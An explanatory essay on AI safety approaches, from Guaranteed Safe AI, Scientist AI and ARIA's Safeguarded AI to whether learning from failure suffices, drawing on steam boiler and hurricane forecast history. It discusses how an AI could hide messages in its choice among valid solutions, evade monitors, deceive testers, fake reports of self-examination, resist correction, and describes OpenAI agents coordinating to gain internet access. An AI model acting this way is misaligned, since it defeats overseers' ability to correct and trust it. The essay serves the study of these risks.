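Dickson and Ammann disagree about how much biology must be modelled to screen out dangerous DNA. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body in detail. Ammann thinks it would be enough to model each of the virus's proteins against the proteins on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could get the virus inside. If none could, the virus could not infect anybody. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it doesn't cover other harmful DNA, such as instructions for a toxin that bacteria make or for a virus that kills crops. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in a talk called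 *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals in this area would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson also accused the approach's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that Dalrymple and colleagues' specifications can include probabilities of harm, and that the aim is a limit people can state and check. That is a fair reading of their paper, but some earlier writing by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which Dickson also criticised, made much stronger claims.

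Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the charge that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could make complicated plans that reliably worked, and that accurate world models must then be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because such an AI might have an accurate model that no person could inspect. A safety proof also has to cover every plan that could work, while an attacker needs to find only one.

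People are the hardest part to model. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, given that the approach is meant for AI systems that might manipulate people. Ammann doesn't claim to have one. She thinks the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and better suited to electricity grids and supply chains. It guards against manipulation mainly by restricting what the AI can communicate. If a problem has only one correct solution and the verifier confirms this, the AI can only give that solution or refuse, which leaves no room for a hidden message. If 1,024 solutions would pass, the AI's choice among them could carry ten bits of hidden information.

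The plan also calls for monitors that switch to the backup when they detect signs that the world model is wrong. These are useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks the condition. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called them an excellent idea but said a real guarantee would make them pointless. On the grid, a monitor would detect that *d* had gone outside its permitted range, but by then one large disturbance might already have pushed the frequency past its limit.

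Dickson's last two objections were practical. He doubted that people could confirm that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof. Ammann's answer is to tie the proof to the system cryptographically and use tamper-resistant hardware, which people would then have to trust. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and results since then fit that expectation. AI agents have written enormous proofs about software and mathematics, where people can write down the rules that matter, but there has been no comparable advance in proofs about viruses or societies.

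A trained model behind such a gate would keep its abilities but could use them only on tasks with a world model and a specification. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified tools, but thinks giving up generally capable AI in favour of them would be uncompetitive. The restriction might matter very little for controlling a grid, but it would rule out most of the job of an assistant that answers email.

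### An AI that answers questions but doesn't act

If people can't write a world model by hand, a computer could learn one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has proposed a *Scientist AI* that would still learn but have a much narrower role than an agent. It would form theories to explain what it observed and use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. People could use it for research, or to judge whether another AI's proposed action was too dangerous to allow.

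Scientist AI's central rule comes from Bayesian statistics. The system would keep many theories, each weighted by its initial plausibility and how well it had predicted the data. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes opening a valve. Under one theory, with 90% of the weight, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000. Under another, with the other 10%, it is 1 in 5. The weighted average is about 2%. A system that had kept only the more likely theory would have reported a risk 200 times lower. If the plant's limit were 1%, Scientist AI would block the action. A more cautious version would use the highest risk given by any theory with substantial weight, which here is 20%.

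Although the rule is derived, almost everything it works on is learned. Nobody can calculate the weights exactly for a realistic set of theories, so Dalrymple and colleagues describe training large neural networks to estimate them. They expect the estimates to improve as the networks get larger or train for longer. They also want people to be able to read the theories. Until the estimates are good enough, a network might give almost no weight to the theory that predicts the accident. The true theory might also be missing from the set, in which case better estimates wouldn't help.

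Scientist AI would therefore need much of the same evidence as any other trained network. Its advantage is that training would reward it only for describing the world accurately, not for getting things done, which removes one reason for a system to deceive its testers. How well this restriction holds also depends on users, who could build an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out each answer.

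Nothing in the design prevents the system from matching ordinary trained models on scientific questions, though keeping many theories takes more computing than keeping one. The system would be at a clear disadvantage in work that consists of acting, such as running a business or repairing software, and companies are competing to sell those abilities.

### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

The largest test of these ideas has been ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. It started in 2024 with three strands. One would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI systems to use the tools, and the third would try them out on physical systems such as power grids. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple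 and colleagues describe.

In November 2025, it stopped the training strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the needed abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page then announces a larger change. The agency dropped the planned second round of work on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, though projects from the first round could finish. ARIA had originally assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, so that a safe way of offering powerful AI could replace a riskier one. It decided that events had proved this assumption false. If anyone can download a dangerous model, a well-guarded alternative doesn't remove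 that model, but software without security holes leaves fewer ways to use it for attacks.

Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that £18 million meant for training went to the tools instead. She gives a technical reason for the new direction and also a political one, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software, and runs until the end of 2027.

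These reasons concern timing and politics. ARIA cancelled the funding round that might have shown whether a gatekeeper could work on a real power grid, and did not report that one had failed there. Grids remain on its list of later applications. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to prove directly that a neural network will keep a real grid stable, and suggests training a second network to serve as a certificate, like the Lyapunov functions that verifiers have checked for a simulated drone.

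The new plan relies on trained models for nearly all the work. AI agents would write the software, the proofs and drafts of the specifications, while people would examine the specifications and a small trusted program would check the proofs. Capability is no longer the obstacle, because the plan can use the best agents available. Ammann lists as an open question whether those models will remain reasonably easy to steer until 2030. Steerability matters most when the models draft specifications, because a proof checker cannot verify that a specification is right.

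## When does learning from failure stop being enough?

Engineers usually discover a mistake in a specification when something goes wrong. They correct it, try again and watch for the next problem. This cycle, called *iterative design*, can work with very little theory as long as engineers can learn from the failures what to change.

### A century of exploding boilers

The steam engine, LeCun's example of an invention that came before its theory, also shows how dangerous that order can be. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure vessels, says that people built high-pressure boilers before they understood them well. For decades, designers and operators made boilers safer mainly by learning from accidents. By one estimate, explosions on American steamboats killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

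*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares the number of steamboat explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. Its figures work out at about 3.8 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1825–1829, 0.9 in 1847–1851 and 0.2 in 1853–1857. The first drop came before any effective regulation, but the steamboat inspection service that Congress created in 1852 probably explains much of the second.

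Many of the improvements were small. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that supplied the boiler with water ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, so the water level fell and the heat weakened the exposed metal. Steamboat engineers knew that low water was associated with explosions, but not why. Shortly before 1852, a pump that kept working at the dock came into wide use.

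Some of the learning was deliberate. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments for the federal government and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a common belief that water in a boiler could break down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. But only 500 copies of the report were printed, apart from a serial version in the Institute's journal, and most people on the rivers never heard of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

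Boilers on land kept exploding. In March 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 explosions in the United States the previous year that killed 259 people and injured 555. The figures came from a company that inspected and insured boilers. Insurers had reason to find out what caused each accident, and some shared what they learned. In 1872, Marten published summaries from a British insurer's files in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*.

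Standards followed slowly. According to Design World, an engineering magazine, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905 and caused a public outcry. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up rules that became state law in 1908, and published the first edition of its Boiler Code in 1914. Some companies had opposed any regulation.

In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1994) compared boilers with the computers that people were starting to put in charge of dangerous machinery. She thought there had been few computer-related accidents because people had been cautious about where they used computers. But as the economic benefits became clearer, people were putting computers in control of far more machines.

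### Hurricane forecasts that every storm scores

Hurricane forecasters learn from failure much faster. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm's centre will be at various times over the next five days. After the season, its staff reconstruct each storm's path and measure the forecasts' errors. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) also compares the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official three-day forecasts missed by an average of 85 nautical miles, compared with 294 for the baseline.

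That year the centre began using AI models in its forecasting. One came from Google DeepMind. Traditional models solve the equations of physics, but this one learned from nearly 20 terabytes of weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. Its average errors in 2025, in nautical miles, were:

| Forecast | DeepMind | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, three days ahead | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Atlantic, five days ahead | 173.1 | 168.5 |
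| Eastern Pacific, three days ahead | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, five days ahead | 87.3 | 111.9 |

These averages are less certain than they look. The Atlantic five-day figures come from 59 forecasts of at most 11 storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so the small official lead there is weak evidence of greater accuracy. DeepMind's model did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September the model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

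Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted three days ahead, to within a few hours, when Hurricane Isaias would hit Florida in October. The errors of two leading physics-based systems were more than double the five-year average. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and one storm is weak evidence. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the National Hurricane Center tested AI models before relying on them and prefers to judge them over many storms. He also says that the official forecast beats any individual model, although the centre's own scores for 2025 showed that DeepMind's model was more accurate at several forecast ranges.

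Forecasters came to trust Google DeepMind's weather model without a full explanation of why it works. The model divides the world into squares 28 kilometres wide, which experts had thought far too coarse for predicting a storm's strength. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the reason for the model's accuracy as an open research question.

The scores also reveal bad models. A European AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but predicted storm strength worse than a simple baseline did. In August 2026, its developers added a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size when they tested it on the 2025 storms.

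People still make the final hurricane forecast. A forecaster quoted in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. The official forecast gives up a little accuracy to stay steadier, because officials use it to decide whether to evacuate people.

### What made these failures useful

People can learn from failures only if they notice them, and soon enough to act on them. A boiler explosion is obvious, and forecasters can compare a storm's predicted path with its recorded one within five days. Clinical trials exist partly because the effects of a drug are often neither obvious nor quick.

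Learning from failure also requires that people survive it and remain able to do better. The steamboat *Moselle* exploded in 1838 and killed 151 people, but others could still investigate and change the law.

Finally, learning from failure works only if the lessons from one version apply to the next. Steamboat engines had a standard design by the end of the 1830s, so a lesson from one boiler usually applied to the next. Likewise, next year's hurricanes will follow the same physics as this year's. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and it is much less clear that one model's faults reveal those of its successor.

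### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that if people can see an AI's faults and correct them, they will probably survive. He concludes that most of the danger lies in cases where iteration fails, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those. Two well-known cases are a sudden leap in an AI's abilities and an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers, but most of the essay is about less dramatic ones.

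One reason learning from failure can stop being enough is that people can hide problems while trying to fix them. Suppose a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and customers get the same faults without any warning. Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings of its answers has the same flaw, because it rewards any fault that the raters overlook.

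That pressure is real, but the company could still count customer complaints. In general, developers can keep some measurements out of training and use them to look for hidden faults. This is easy for a weather model, which can't influence where a storm goes, but harder for a language model that can recognise a test.

People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines somebody asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it can be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not lead anyone to ask. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot made a less serious oversight in 1769, when he built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and it reportedly ran into a wall.

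People could ask an AI what they have overlooked, but they might be unable to judge the answer. Wentworth's example is a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the procedure is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right. He could make a pinch of the powder and set fire to it, but Wentworth thinks it unwise for people to follow a procedure they don't understand on the advice of an AI that may be hostile. Whether Wentworth is right depends on how dangerous the smallest useful experiment is, and for gunpowder that experiment is fairly safe.

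Feedback can also come too slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test would have revealed the harm it did to whole populations over decades. Wentworth worries that AI could similarly make people less intelligent or more aggressive without anyone noticing for years. Theory can help people foresee such harm. Public health experts objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, though manufacturers sold it anyway. The experts didn't need a long trial because they already knew how lead poisons the body.

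Wentworth's last problem is that some goals are hard to measure. He quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, on the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test several messages and see which ones work, but there is no similar result to check when trying to help him decide. If developers reward an AI whenever Bob reports feeling well informed, they could reward clever persuasion as much as honest help.

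This is the hardest of Wentworth's points to answer. Forecasters can directly measure the error they want to reduce, which is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. When heart drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients, researchers could discover the mistake by counting deaths. Nobody has a comparable way to count how often an AI has helped people think for themselves.

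Critics object that Wentworth presents a false choice between iteration working and iteration failing. Even when failures in real use are hidden or too harmful to learn from, developers can still learn from experiments designed to produce similar failures. For example, they can train a small model to deceive people and see which methods expose it. The Franklin Institute's team similarly made boilers fail on purpose in its quarry.

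Wentworth's optimism about the cases where iteration works also needs qualifying, because people still have to make the corrections. The Franklin Institute's findings were available to steamboat owners more than a decade before most owners heard about them. An AI company racing its competitors might likewise skip corrections it knows how to make.

### Getting the first critical try right

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people will have to make advanced AI safe on the first *critical try*, meaning the first time they run an AI so capable that they couldn't stop it if it turned against them. If that try failed, no one would be able to learn from it. All the earlier evidence would come from weaker systems, which might have behaved well only because they had no chance of succeeding if they misbehaved.

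In his 2022 response, Christiano agreed that people have to get the first critical try right, but he didn't accept that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Researchers can study small-scale versions of the failures they fear, and they can work towards standards they can't yet meet for understanding networks. He thought the main difference from ordinary engineering was that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead. An aircraft that can't stay up is useless, but a company can build and sell a very capable AI without knowing whether it is safe. Christiano thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

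Events have supported him on one point. When groups of OpenAI agents coordinated to get internet access in 2026, they were capable enough to behave in a worrying way but not to do irreparable damage, so people could study what had happened. It is less certain how far such lessons apply to more capable agents, which today's measures may not contain. A later model that passes every test an earlier one failed may be safer or just better at passing tests.

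There may also be no single critical try, because AI systems could gain influence gradually, with many partial failures. That would give people more chances to correct mistakes, but slow, unmeasured harms like those of leaded petrol would matter more.

### Could people iterate towards an AI that accepts correction?

Correcting an AI step by step is much easier if the AI cooperates. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts correction, even being retrained or shut down. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines an AI called Yunna that is corrigible in situations like those in its training but might go badly wrong in others. Yunna is about as capable as a thousand very intelligent people who think fast and work closely together. Its developers can read its reasoning, control how many copies run and set traps to catch misbehaviour.

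Harms asks whether they could gradually make Yunna fully corrigible. He thinks trying this with a superintelligent AI would be reckless and would probably fail. He and Wentworth disagree only about whether anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

Harms reduces Wentworth's problems to three. The first is that Yunna might suddenly become more capable, though careful watchers might notice and shut it down. The second is deception, which would be less likely than usual because a partly corrigible AI would look for faults in its own thinking and report them. The third and worst is that nobody can define corrigibility exactly, so the developers might train Yunna towards a flawed version of it. Harms hopes that corrigibility is a simpler target than human values. He suggests that philosophers could check Yunna's ideas about corrigibility after other programs had paraphrased them, which would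 give Yunna less opportunity to manipulate the philosophers.

Harms guesses that these three problems have a 25%, 50% and 70% chance of causing disaster, though he describes these estimates as thinking out loud. If the problems are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they tended to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30%, but any danger he has left out would lower it.

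Wentworth replied that training rewards what an AI writes rather than how it thinks. Yunna might earn high scores for convincing reports of searching its own mind for faults, and faking the search could be easier than doing it. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic researchers found that Claude gave a false account of how it had added two numbers.

Harms compares Yunna to a student who passes algebra tests. The teacher can set harder questions, check for hidden devices and ask for an essay on the principles of algebra, and at some point can reasonably conclude that the student knows the subject. Harms thinks behaviour can also reveal motives. A beaver that tries to build a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water probably wants to stop the sound. But unlike the beaver, Yunna might know that the situation is an experiment.

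Wentworth thinks people who measure something easy as evidence about something hard are usually wrong about how the two are connected, so they would do better to ignore the evidence. That is too strong as a general rule. Genetic evidence about a drug's target, for example, is indirect but helps predict which drugs will succeed. Researchers know this only because they could compare the evidence with later trial results. A comparable check on corrigibility would mean giving a powerful AI a real opportunity to resist correction.

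### Does theory escape the problem?

MIRI wanted researchers to work out the theory of advanced AI first because it didn't expect trial and error to be enough. But a theory can be wrong, as was the belief that boilers exploded because water turned into hydrogen. People also have to test theories, and they learn that one is wrong when its predictions fail.

A good theory makes each failure more informative. In a cylindrical boiler, the stress that pulls the metal apart around the circumference is

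stress = pressure × radius / thickness

Langlois and colleagues describe typical steamboat boilers as 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the stress in the walls is 100 × 21 / 0.25, or 8,400 pounds per square inch. A boiler half as wide, made from the same quarter-inch iron, reaches that stress at a pressure of 200. An engineer can therefore burst a small boiler in a quarry and use the result to estimate the pressure at which a steamboat's boiler will fail.

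The formula doesn't include the strength of the iron, which falls when the fire heats metal with no water behind it. A boiler can then burst at a pressure that would normally be safe. Devices based on research can also fail. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, describes a controversial safety guard that the US Treasury introduced on steamboats under the 1852 law, and treats its history as a failure of scientific technology.

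AI researchers have nothing like the boiler formula for the behaviour they most want to predict. Scaling laws let them use small models to forecast a large model's average error, but nobody can calculate how a much larger model will behave from a small model's tendency to deceive. In the passage Wentworth quotes, Christiano argues that people still need data to improve at tasks like helping Bob, but also need to understand how to learn from that data.

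Even if someone had a theory of advanced AI, it could be wrong about something that appears only in the most capable systems. Its first failed prediction might then come at the critical try. A theory that also made predictions about weaker systems would give people a chance to find its mistakes earlier.
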